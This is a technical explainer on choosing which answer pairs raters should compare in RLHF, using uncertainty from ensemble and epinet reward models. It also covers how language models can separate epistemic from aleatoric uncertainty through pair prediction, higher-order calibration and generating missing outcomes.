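Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to people's preferences. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Every comparison takes a rater's time, so it is better to show raters pairs whose outcome would give useful information for training the reward model. Researchers call this problem of choosing pairs a duelling bandit, because the agent picks two arms (here, answers) at a time and learns only which of them won.

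### Rewards and choices

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and swap its output layer for a small network called a head. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and the head turns that list into a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two answers into the probability that a rater chooses the first:

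P(first) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)].

The probability that a rater picks the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.73 for rewards of 2 and 1, and also for rewards of 12 and 11. Training lowers the log loss on the raters' choices. With a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 nats if the rater picks the first answer and 1.31 nats if the rater picks the second.

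Many pairs would teach the reward model almost nothing. Suppose it has two heads, which give the first answer in each pair these probabilities of winning:

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A good answer and a bad one | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Two different answers of unknown quality | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

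Raters will split about evenly on the near-duplicates, no matter how many raters the developer asks. On the second pair, nearly all of them will make the choice that both heads already predict. A choice on the third pair is evidence for one head and against the other.

Selecting pairs by entropy would be even worse here than in text classification. A pool of texts may contain few ambiguous ones, but a language model can produce near-duplicate answers to almost any prompt, and a choice between near-duplicates has the highest possible entropy.

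### A first test with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether a reward model's uncertainty can find the useful pairs. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model generated answers and a selection rule picked two of them:

| Rule | How it picks two answers |
|---|---|
| Passive | Takes two at random, as RLHF systems typically do |
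| Boltzmann | Draws two at random, favouring those with a high predicted reward |
| Infomax | Takes the pair whose choice probability varies most over draws of the epistemic index z |
| Double Thompson sampling | Takes the best answer under one z and the best under another |

Nano stayed fixed throughout, and the three active rules chose from 100 candidates. Boltzmann used a reward model with a single head. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used an ENN with ten heads, where z selects the head. A penalty pulled each head towards its own random starting weights. This replaced separate prior functions and, like them, keeps the heads' predictions different where data is scarce.

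A reward model simulated all the raters. It was built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices that Anthropic had collected, and it matched about 75 per cent of the human choices held back for testing. For each pair of answers, it computed the probability that a rater would prefer the first, then chose the first with that probability. Two simulated raters given the same pair agreed only about 62 per cent of the time on average, the rate expected if three quarters of raters preferred one answer. Much of the uncertainty about a single choice was therefore aleatoric.

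To score an agent, Dwaracherla and colleagues used its reward model to select the best of 100 Nano answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. The agent's win rate was the average probability that the simulator would prefer the selected answer to an ordinary answer from Nano.

Double Thompson sampling performed best, needing about a tenth of the comparisons to match the win rate that passive selection reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first and then fell far behind. The researchers suspect that it kept refining estimates for answers that were already clearly poor, much as BALD would select tax notices to label for a classifier of film reviews. Boltzmann, the best of the many rules they tried that use only a single reward estimate, also needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling.

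They also compared the two kinds of reward model after training each on 40,000 comparisons. Marginal log loss was similar, but the ENN's joint log loss on dyadic batches was much better. They say these scores use preference probabilities, which suggests that repeated copies of a pair did not all share one recorded choice. If so, the one-label rule that could explain much of the epinet's lead on ImageNet would not help here, because simulated raters disagree too often.

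Good joint predictions did not guarantee good queries, however. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same type of ENN, and one did far better than the other. (The printed pseudocode for infomax also leaves out the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula, although the training loss has them.)

The paper tracks the reward models' predictions for one prompt through training. The simulator prefers the first of two answers 57.5 per cent of the time. Under Boltzmann exploration, the model came to favour the second answer. Under double Thompson sampling, the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred also dipped below one half at times, but the upper end of its uncertainty range stayed above one half. The agent therefore continued to treat the first answer as possibly the preferred one, and eventually favoured it. This is a single selected prompt with a narrow preference,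 so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

The win rates of all four rules levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the heads, which were small networks on top of frozen features.

### One hundred heads on a nine-billion-parameter model

An overlapping team at Google DeepMind lifted the restriction to a fixed language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which appeared in March 2026. They started from a version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, with nine billion parameters and no previous RLHF. Their method repeats this loop:

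1. Take 64 new prompts and sample 16 answers to each from the current language model.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, compute the choice probability under each of 100 heads.
3. Send the pair whose probability has the largest variance across heads to a simulated rater.
4. Update the reward model on the 64 choices.
5. Update the language model with the new reward model, and return to step 1.

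The reward model is an ENN whose index z is a whole number from 0 to 100. At z = 0, the main head gives the ordinary reward estimate. For any other z, the model adds the outputs of the z-th prior head, which has fixed random weights, and the z-th trained head. The model is therefore an ensemble with prior functions rather than an epinet, and the ensemble members share one language model.

All the heads read the same features from the language model. Training the main head changes that model, but the team freezes it while updating the other 100 trained heads. The team reports that the extra heads add well under 5 per cent to the number of parameters.

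### Choice variance as a joint prediction

The selection rule implicitly uses a joint prediction. As with the variance score for film reviews, the variance across heads is a joint probability minus the product of the marginals. Here, it is the probability that two raters both choose the first answer, minus what that probability would be if their choices were independent. If half the heads give the first answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the variance is ½ × (0.9² + 0.1²) − 0.5² = 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and seeing one rater choose the first answer would raise the prediction for the next rater from 0.5 to 0.82.

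The index must also stay the same for both answers in a pair. For example, one head might give two answers rewards of 3 and 2, while another gives them −1 and −2. Each answer's reward looks very uncertain on its own, but both heads put the first answer ahead by 1. Both therefore predict that it wins with probability 0.73, so having a person compare the answers would not help to decide between the heads.

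*Efficient Exploration at Scale* gives examples of pairs that the rule selects and rejects. One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest is "positive" and "Neutral." For a reading-comprehension question, the pair with the smallest variance consists of two nearly identical sentences, and the pair with the largest consists of two answers that support the same conclusion in different ways.

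These examples come from the reward model before any feedback, when the heads have random weights, so the variance cannot reflect anything learned from raters. Each head gives nearly the same reward to answers with nearly the same features, but not to answers with different features. The rule therefore initially favors dissimilar answers and becomes more selective only as the heads learn. A simpler method that always sent raters the two least similar answers might capture some of the benefit. The paper contains no such comparison, so it's hard to tell how much the learned part of the uncertainty contributes.

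### Updating the language model without a collapse

The language model learns from the reward model's predictions rather than directly from the raters. If the reward model predicts that one answer beats another with probability 0.7, the first answer gets a training signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, which makes the language model more likely to produce it, and the second gets −0.2. A penalty keeps the language model close to a running average of its recent versions.

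Earlier algorithms that update continuously in this way improve for a while and then collapse. The DeepMind team prevents this by adding a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, the signals above would become +0.25 and −0.15, so training would push the better answer up a little harder than it pushes the worse one down. The team doesn't report the value it used or offer a theory of why the nudge works. It also tried reverting to a version from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, but both led to lower win rates.

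### What the tenfold saving includes

The team compared four algorithms, all with simulated raters:

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Updates | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all choices are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Retrains from scratch every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | Current model | After every 64 choices, with the nudge | Random |
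| Information-directed exploration | Current model | After every 64 choices, with the nudge | Largest variance |

Each win rate compares a trained model with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000. This is the paper's main result, and it reflects the combined effect of every difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

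Comparing the exploring agent with the online agent is the best way to measure what exploration adds. Apart from how they choose pairs and the exploring agent's extra heads, the two differ mainly in that the exploring agent's main head has hidden layers while the online agent's is linear. The team found that hidden layers did not help the other algorithms. The exploring agent performed better, but the paper reports a reduction in labels only relative to offline training. Online training without exploration also did much better than offline training, so a developer who already updates models online should expect adding the heads to reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

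The four curves don't isolate the effect of the nudge, because both online algorithms use it and the other two don't. The separate experiment on collapse shows that the online algorithm depends on the nudge. Without it, online training would compare much less favourably with offline training on long runs.

The benefit of online updating is also hard to isolate because the online algorithm gets more training out of each choice. For every 64 choices, it trains the language model on 512 ordered pairs. Only 128 of these are pairs that raters compared, each used in both orders. The rest match answers that the reward model scored high with answers it scored low, and two thirds of them are for an additional batch of prompts with no human labels. The offline algorithm trains on one random pair per prompt, in both orders. Part of the gap between the two algorithms may therefore come from the online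 algorithm's additional pairs rather than from fresh answers.

Until the periodic algorithm has gathered 25,600 choices, its answers come from the starting model, as in offline training. It therefore doesn't help to separate these effects at the headline figure of 20,000 choices, where any difference has to come from the features of the two online algorithms.

### The projected thousandfold gain

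*Efficient Exploration at Scale* also predicts that its method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. To get this figure, the team fitted a curve to the win rates of each algorithm:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. At n = a the win rate is one half, so the model ties with the starting model. For n above a, the share of comparisons the model loses falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n, and b determines that factor.

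Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match n exploring labels. The saving, which is that number divided by n, grows in proportion to n^(c−1), where c is the exploring algorithm's b divided by the offline algorithm's b. The paper doesn't state the fitted values, but its two headline figures imply that c is about 2.2. From 20,000 to a million labels, n grows by a factor of 50 while the saving grows from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100.

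The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. If c were 1.9, the saving at a million labels would be about 340-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Noise in either curve could easily produce an error of this size, and the team had only 200,000 training prompts from which to estimate both slopes. The projection extends the exploring curve to at least five times the range of the data, and the offline curve to 5,000 times. Even at 200,000 labels, the same arithmetic gives a saving of about 150-fold, and checking that would require an offline run on 30 million labels.

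The formula also assumes that every algorithm approaches a win rate of 100 per cent with enough labels, but the win rates in the 2024 experiments levelled off. If offline training levels off below the win rate that exploration reaches at a million labels, no number of offline labels will match it, so the saving has no finite value. If exploration levels off first, the saving could stop growing much earlier. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving depends on a curve that nobody has tested at that scale.

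### One simulator for feedback and scoring

Even the measured saving comes from an experiment without human raters. The team trained a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro on real human choices, then used it both to give feedback during training and to calculate the win rates afterwards. The new prompts test whether learning carries over to other questions, but not whether a different judge would agree with the reward model. If the reward model scores long answers higher than people would, a more efficient learner would pick up that bias sooner, and its win rate would rise as a result.

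The simulator also draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one the reward model assumes. Real people's choices may not follow it. For example, a group of raters can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can represent. The variance across heads measures uncertainty about which rewards are right, so it does not indicate whether the formula itself is wrong.

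The DeepMind team argues that its results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter model and makes more complex choices. This addresses the concern that the task was too simple, but not the concern about using one judge for everything. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) includes an easy improvement, which is to score answers with two separate judges. In its experiments on Anthropic's preference data, a reward head on a frozen Gemma 2 model picks one of eight answers, and two other reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then score the pick. A gain that appears under both judges is less likely to be due to a quirk of one.

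Outsiders cannot easily check the DeepMind results, because the prompts come from an internal collection and the paper states that it does not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It also reports no joint log loss for the 100-head reward model, so the evidence that such models make better joint predictions of choices than a single head comes from the smaller ten-head ENN of 2024.

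### A test on summaries in Singapore

Independent researchers have tested the general idea in settings that are easier to inspect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. Their agent, SEA, updates the language model as choices arrive, like the later DeepMind method. Its reward model is an ensemble of heads on a frozen network. SEA picks the first answer by Thompson sampling, which means it chooses a head at random and takes the candidate that head scores highest. It then picks the candidate whose estimated chance of beating the first answer varies most across heads.

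SEA beat both offline training and passive online training at all three sizes and with three different training losses. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that trains the language model on choices without going through a reward model, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as passive online training. Passive online training also updates the language model continuously, so this reduction is a better measure of the value of exploration than the tenfold reduction relative to offline training.

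SEA also trains on additional pairs labelled by its own reward model, which could account for part of the saving. Liu and colleagues separated the effect of these pairs from that of active exploration in further runs with the smallest model. Two agents learned a reward model and used it to choose the best of several answers at test time, but did not train on the additional pairs. The agent that explored actively did better than the one that took random pairs. Adding the self-labelled pairs improved results again. An agent with a fixed language model, as in the 2024 DeepMind experiments, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

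They also compared three ways of choosing pairs:

| Rule | Answers shown to raters during training | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers by Thompson sampling | Best | Improved most slowly |
| Pair with the largest variance | Worst | Better |
| First by Thompson sampling, second by variance | Between the two | Best |

The right rule thus depends on who sees the answers. A chatbot that asks its own users to compare answers should make sure both are good, which favours Thompson sampling. A company that pays raters can show them bad answers if it learns more that way.

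These results seem to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found double Thompson sampling far better than selection by variance. A changing language model may explain the difference. When the language model is fixed, poor answers keep appearing among the 100 candidates, and infomax can go on choosing them for comparison indefinitely. A model that improves during training produces fewer poor answers, so fewer comparisons are wasted. This would also explain why the DeepMind team could return to selection by variance in 2026, although its paper doesn't discuss the switch.

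In most of these experiments, the simulated rater was a reward model that always picked the higher-scoring answer, which makes learning easier than it would be with people. SEA was still the most efficient method when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the rater. However, of two rival exploration methods, the one that had done better at the smallest size finished behind passive training, while the other now finished ahead of passive training. The ranking of exploration methods can evidently depend on the rater.

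### When uncertain pairs make poor training data

The most awkward result for uncertainty-based selection comes from a group at ETH Zurich. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 open-weight models of very different sizes. An ENN reward model, again an ensemble of heads on a frozen network, guided the choice of one pair per prompt. A large language model then scored both answers and so decided which was better. The researchers used the resulting choices to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. These are the improvements over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and taken from one benchmark for the reward model:

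| Rule | Answers it pairs | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | The two with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that may each be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be best and one that may be worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
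| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice. The rules designed to find a large difference in quality did far better. After 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB produced better fine-tuned models than random choice did with 60,000. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models could be noise.

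Uncertainty may have had little to do with that success. DeltaQwen had the highest fine-tuning score without using a reward model or a judge. Another rule, which had the judge score all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst, improved the fine-tuned model by 0.111. Double reversed Thompson sampling averaged 0.114 across five random seeds. These scores are so close that choosing pairs by a known gap in quality seems to work as well as choosing them by a gap estimated from uncertain rewards. However, double reversed Thompson sampling requires the judge to score only two answers per prompt instead of 30.

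Melikidze and colleagues attribute the failures to choosing pairs that don't suit DPO. Double Thompson sampling tends to pair two strong answers, and a choice between them gives a weak and noisy training signal. Liu and colleagues noticed the same weakness when both answers came from Thompson sampling. The pairs that improve a reward model most are not necessarily the best for training a language model. Infomax fits this explanation fairly well, since it did about as well as random choice for reward models and worse only for fine-tuning.

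The DeepMind method of 2026 largely avoids the conflict because it uses different pairs for the two purposes. Raters compare the pair with the largest variance, and their choices train the reward model. The language model also trains on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which have the kind of gap that worked well for DPO. Methods that train the language model only on the raters' choices have to find pairs that serve both purposes.

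The Zurich experiment also discards the joint information that an ENN provides. Its infomax rule calculates a separate range of plausible rewards for each answer by taking the average across heads plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then combines the ranges as if the two rewards could vary independently. In the earlier example, one head gives two answers rewards of 3 and 2, and the other gives them −1 and −2. With a multiple of 1, the first reward ranges from −1 to 3 and the second from −2 to 2. The first answer's chance of winning could then be anything from 5 to 99 per cent, so the pair looks extremely informative. But the chance is 73 per cent under both heads, so the variance rule would give the pair a score of zero.

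The double Thompson sampling in this experiment has the same flaw. It draws a separate random reward for every answer from that answer's range, which amounts to redrawing z for each input, whereas the DeepMind version scores all the answers with one head. A training penalty that pulls the rewards towards zero should limit how far the heads drift apart, but it does not restore the link between two answers to the same prompt. The poor results for infomax and double Thompson sampling are therefore weak evidence against rules that use the heads jointly. Running both versions on the same 30 answers per prompt would show how much the joint information helps.

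It is also unclear which kind of reward model gives the best uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several under a common evaluation and found that the best method varied from case to case. Starting from a language model already fine-tuned for the task made the reward models more accurate. The paper did not test the estimates by using them to train language models, so it does not show whether reward models that score better on uncertainty need fewer human comparisons in practice.

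## Telling ignorance from ambiguity in a language model's answers

Reward models need extra heads to represent epistemic uncertainty, but a language model that writes the answers itself may not need an added network at all. It predicts text piece by piece, conditioning each piece on everything before it, so it already assigns a probability to any sequence of answers. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a question x, the chain rule gives

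P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁).

The answers are dependent because the first one is included in the prompt, not because of an epistemic index. This does not establish whether the dependence is meaningful.

### Evidence and copying

Suppose a model answers two questions, and each time gives both possible answers a 50 per cent chance. The first question is whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, and people split evenly on it. The second is which of two villages lies further north. Everyone who looks it up gives the same answer, but the model hasn't learned which.

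As with the fair and fixed coins, after hearing one person's answer, the model should put the chance that the next person gives the same answer at 50 per cent for the tomato but nearly 100 per cent for the villages, provided the first person looked it up. In general, the first answer should change the prediction of the second only as far as it is evidence about how people answer that question.

In ordinary text, one answer may resemble another for many other reasons. People quote each other, agree out of politeness, or repeat a phrase because it is in front of them. Suppose a model copies the first answer a fifth of the time and otherwise predicts correctly. For the tomato, it would give two people both saying "fruit" a probability of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30, when the correct value is 0.25. A model that believed the share of people saying "fruit" was either 28 or 72 per cent would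 make the same prediction. Copying therefore makes ambiguity look like ignorance, while a habit of avoiding repetition can hide ignorance.

A prompt can state that two people answered independently, but the model's probabilities may not respect that.

### Feeding answers back into the prompt

The easiest way to get a joint prediction is iterated prompting. We sample an answer, add it to the prompt as somebody else's reply, ask the same question again, and measure how much the probabilities change. This doesn't require training or knowing the correct answers.

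A general property of KL divergence shows what the movement can tell us. Let Q be the model's joint distribution over two answers, with marginals Q₁ and Q₂, and let P be the true distribution, under which the two answers are independent. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) ≥ KL(Q ‖ Q₁ × Q₂).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the answers, and we can compute it from the model alone. The inequality holds because, among distributions that treat the answers as independent, the product of Q's marginals is the closest to Q. So if the model's answers depend on each other, its joint prediction must be at least as far from the truth as their mutual information. For the two villages, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the tomato, it is zero without copying and 0.02 nats with it.

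The bound has two weaknesses. First, it concerns the *joint* prediction, so copying counts as an error even when the model's prediction for a single answer is exactly right. Second, a low value proves very little, because iterated prompting can detect some of a model's uncertainty but not its confident mistakes. For example, a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, whatever the prompt contains, has zero mutual information and is still wrong.

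### Training on pairs of answers

To deal with copying, Johnson and colleagues collect two real, independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, showing it the first when it predicts the second. They compare showing the first answer to letting a student peek at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student didn't know the answer. With this training, copying raises the loss on questions like the tomato one and lowers it on questions like the villages one.

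A model trained this way can estimate its own error. Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, and let p be the true share of people who would give the answer y, which varies from question to question. If the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, its probability of y as the first answer is the average of p over the group. Its probability of getting y twice is the average of p², because the two answers to any one question are independent. The average of p² minus the square of the average is the variance of p, which is also the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the truth. Therefore

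average squared error = P(y) × [P(y again | y) − P(y)].

Suppose the question is about a digit of π that the model hasn't learned. The model gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1, but people who know the digit always agree, so seeing one answer raises the probability of the same answer to 1. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A direct calculation gives the same result. For any given digit, the true share of people who answer with it is 1 in a tenth of cases, which differs from the model's probability by 0.9. In the other cases the share is 0, which differs by 0.1. The average squared difference is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

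For whole sentences, Johnson and colleagues prefer a ratio, which they use as a measure of confidence:

C = P(y) / P(y again | y).

Any particular sentence is improbable, even if it is true, because there are many ways to phrase an answer. The ratio corrects for this. Suppose people who are asked about a digit name it half the time, call it odd or even 45 per cent of the time, and spell it out 5 per cent of the time:

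| What the model has learned | Answer | P(y) | P(y again given y) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this digit | "It is 7" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nothing about this digit | "It is odd" | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| The digit is 7 | "It is spelled S-E-V-E-N" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The top and bottom answers are equally improbable, but one has a 90 per cent chance of being false and the other is certainly true. A filter based on probability alone would treat them the same.

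If the pair predictions are calibrated, the chance that y is an answer nobody would give (p = 0) is at most 1 − C. This is because C equals the square of the average of p, divided by the average of p². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that ratio is at most the share of questions for which p is above zero. In the table, the chance is exactly 1 − C.

Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a check that works for any model on yes-or-no questions. Two answers to the same question, y₁ and y₂, are each coded as 1 or 0. The true probability of a 1 is p, and the model's probability is p̂. Because the answers are independent, (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) averages to the squared error, (p − p̂)², over many such pairs. Held-out pairs therefore show how much to enlarge a model's own error estimates. The same check would work on the spread of an epinet's predictions.

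All of this measures agreement with the people who supplied the answers. If nearly everyone shares a misconception, a well-trained pair predictor will reproduce it with confidence close to 1.

### An epinet's estimates against real disagreement

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images for which more than 50 people labelled each image. With that many labels, the share of people choosing each class is nearly known, so the researchers could compare a model's estimate of its squared error with the actual error. They also made a harder version by adding extra classes and scrambling the pixels in the middle of each image. One of their baselines was an epinet:

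| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The epinet's estimate was about a fifth of its actual error on the standard task and about half on the harder one. It at least rose when the task got harder, whereas the ensemble's estimate did not change even though its error nearly tripled.

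This is a poor result for the epinet, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers tuned each method's settings for likelihood on held-out data and deliberately avoided tuning for the quality of the error estimates. For an epinet, that presumably means marginal likelihood, which on the Neural Testbed favoured prior scales too small for good joint predictions. The epinet's spread is also supposed to represent only what could be learned from more data of the same kind, while the actual error includes patterns that the network can't fit however much data it gets. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction cares about both, and only the pair predictors estimated both.

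### Digits of π and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer with 19 million weights to write statements about the digits of π. Each training example contained two true statements about the same digit, and early digits came up more often than late ones. The researchers then sampled 120 statements from the model about each of the first 3,000 digits and checked them.

The share of false statements was generally a little below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Filtering by C let the model give more answers than filtering by a sentence's probability or by how many sampled answers had the same meaning, and the rate of false answers was similar or lower.

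In one printed example, the method nearly works as it should. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "That's an even number" a confidence of 0.53, and half of all digits are even. It gave "That is spelled with 5 letters" 0.28, and three in ten digits have five-letter names. But it gave confidences of 0.25 and 0.29 to two ways of saying that the digit was six, when a model that knew nothing about the digit would give each 0.1. Either the model favoured six, or it didn't make full use of the first answer.

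The model was also sometimes miscalibrated over whole sentences. C should never exceed 1, but it did for some samples, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually after the model had produced a garbled sentence. The researchers suggest rejecting answers whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

Their last experiment put an agent on a grid where it could take a short cut across a frozen lake, part of which was unsafe. The human-style demonstrations always avoid the unsafe patch, but the model can see the patch in only half of the episodes. A model that simply imitated the demonstrations would cross the ice at random when the patch was hidden. The researchers trained an 85-million-weight transformer on pairs of demonstrations that shared the same unsafe patch, and rejected any path whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05. The agent crossed the lake as the experts did when the patch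 was visible, but only paths around the lake passed this test when it was hidden.

In both tasks, the researchers could generate as many pairs as they liked. Collecting second answers from real people roughly doubles the cost of each question, but Johnson and colleagues expect that, for large models, collecting them will be easier than modifying the network.

### What a third and fourth answer add

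Pairs of answers determine the variance of p but not its whole distribution. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a large group of questions that it can't tell apart. In one case, the true share of people saying "yes" is 0.25 for half of the questions and 0.75 for the other half. In another, it is 0.5 for three quarters of the questions, 0 for an eighth, and 1 for an eighth. Both cases give two "yes" answers to the same question with probability 0.3125 and three with probability 0.21875. They first differ at four "yes" answers, which have probability 0.160 in the first case and 0.172 in the second. The difference matters because nobody would say "yes" to an eighth of the questions in the second case, while the first case has no such questions. C is 0.8 in both, so the bound from pairs allows up to 20 per cent of the questions to be of this kind.

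Ahdritz and colleagues generalise pair prediction to any number of answers. A model has k-th order calibration if, whenever it predicts a distribution over the results of asking k people, those results occur with the predicted frequencies. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and calibrated pair prediction is k = 2. As k grows, k-th order calibration approaches what they call higher-order calibration, in which the model's predicted mixture of candidate probabilities matches the real mixture across all inputs that receive the same prediction.

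If a model is higher-order calibrated and we use entropy to split its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, the aleatoric part equals the true average ambiguity of the inputs in the group, and the epistemic part equals the average KL divergence of their true label distributions from the group's average. This holds without any assumption about the data, whereas Bayesian methods usually assume that the true process is one of the candidates. For yes-or-no questions, two answers per question are enough if we measure ambiguity by 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy.

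A developer can also add this calibration to a finished classifier. The procedure sorts inputs into groups by the classifier's prediction, collects k labels for each of many inputs in every group, and uses the observed mixture of results as the new prediction. Ahdritz and colleagues prove how many inputs suffice. To get within 0.1 of the true k-label mixture with 95 per cent confidence, their formula asks for the following:

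| Possible labels | Answers per input | Inputs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | About 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | About 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | About 13 million |

Their own test used 5,000 CIFAR-10H images spread over 100 groups, far short of these numbers, and still worked reasonably well, so the formula is pessimistic. Using more labels per image made the estimates of ambiguity more accurate, with a clear gain beyond two. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognise easily. The most aleatoric images were largely poor-quality pictures on which people disagreed.

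The procedure is much harder to apply to free text, because the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. To use it with a language model, one would have to ask only multiple-choice questions or first group the answers by meaning.

### Generating the answers that are missing

A sequence model can also simulate the people nobody has asked yet. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* treats uncertainty as missing outcomes. If we could see every future answer to a question, we would know the share of people who say "yes", and there would be nothing left to be uncertain about. The method replaces the posterior of Bayesian inference with these steps:

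1. Put the answers observed so far in the model's context.
2. Sample the next answer, add it to the context, and repeat until the sequence is complete.
3. Compute the quantity of interest, such as the share of "yes" answers.
4. Start again from the observed answers, many times over.

The spread of results across runs represents epistemic uncertainty. In runs of 100 generated answers to the tomato question, the share of "fruit" answers would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent, and longer runs would narrow that range. For the villages, each run would end at 0 or 100 per cent, however long it was.

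If the model's sequence predictions are exactly right, each run is an exact sample from the posterior. With an imperfect model, the expected KL divergence of the generated outcomes from the true posterior is at most the model's excess log loss on complete sequences, multiplied by the number of actions if there are several. This holds even if an agent chose which outcomes to observe. (The printed statement has the two distributions in the wrong order. If heads is certain and a model gives it 99 per cent, the excess loss is 0.01 nats, but the divergence in the printed order is infinite.)

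The excess loss adds up over the whole sequence, and the guarantee doesn't provide a way to keep it low. The paper lists four options: prompting a language model, adding examples of past sequences to the prompt, fine-tuning, and training from scratch. In a partly simulated news-recommendation task, the group fine-tuned a language model to predict responses from headlines and found that the generated sequences gave accurate ranges for an article's popularity. Zhang and colleagues use the same procedure when users have different features, sampling the features of future users along with the missing outcomes.

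### Do a model's simulated answers hold together?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether ordinary language models can be trusted to fill in outcomes like this. In its example, a company is running a headache-drug trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results, then decides whether to continue the trial based on all 100.

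The order of the patients carries no information, so the prediction for patient 51 should equal the prediction for patient 100, averaged over whatever the model generates in between. This is called the martingale property, and any Bayesian model of exchangeable data has it. For a coin with a uniform prior that has landed heads 30 times in 50, the probability of heads on the next flip is 31/52, or 0.596. If we generate that flip, the probability for the one after it becomes 32/53 or 31/53, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, is again 0.596. If a language model's predictions drift as it generates more outcomes, it is changing its estimate based on data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

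They gave models 50 coin flips with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and asked them to continue. They also tried numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short sentences about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They compared each model with a Bayesian reference:

| Data | Generated outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25 | Most models within the expected range, but GPT-4 often outside |
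| Coin flips | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Bell-curve numbers | 50 | Clear deviations for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diseases | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated |

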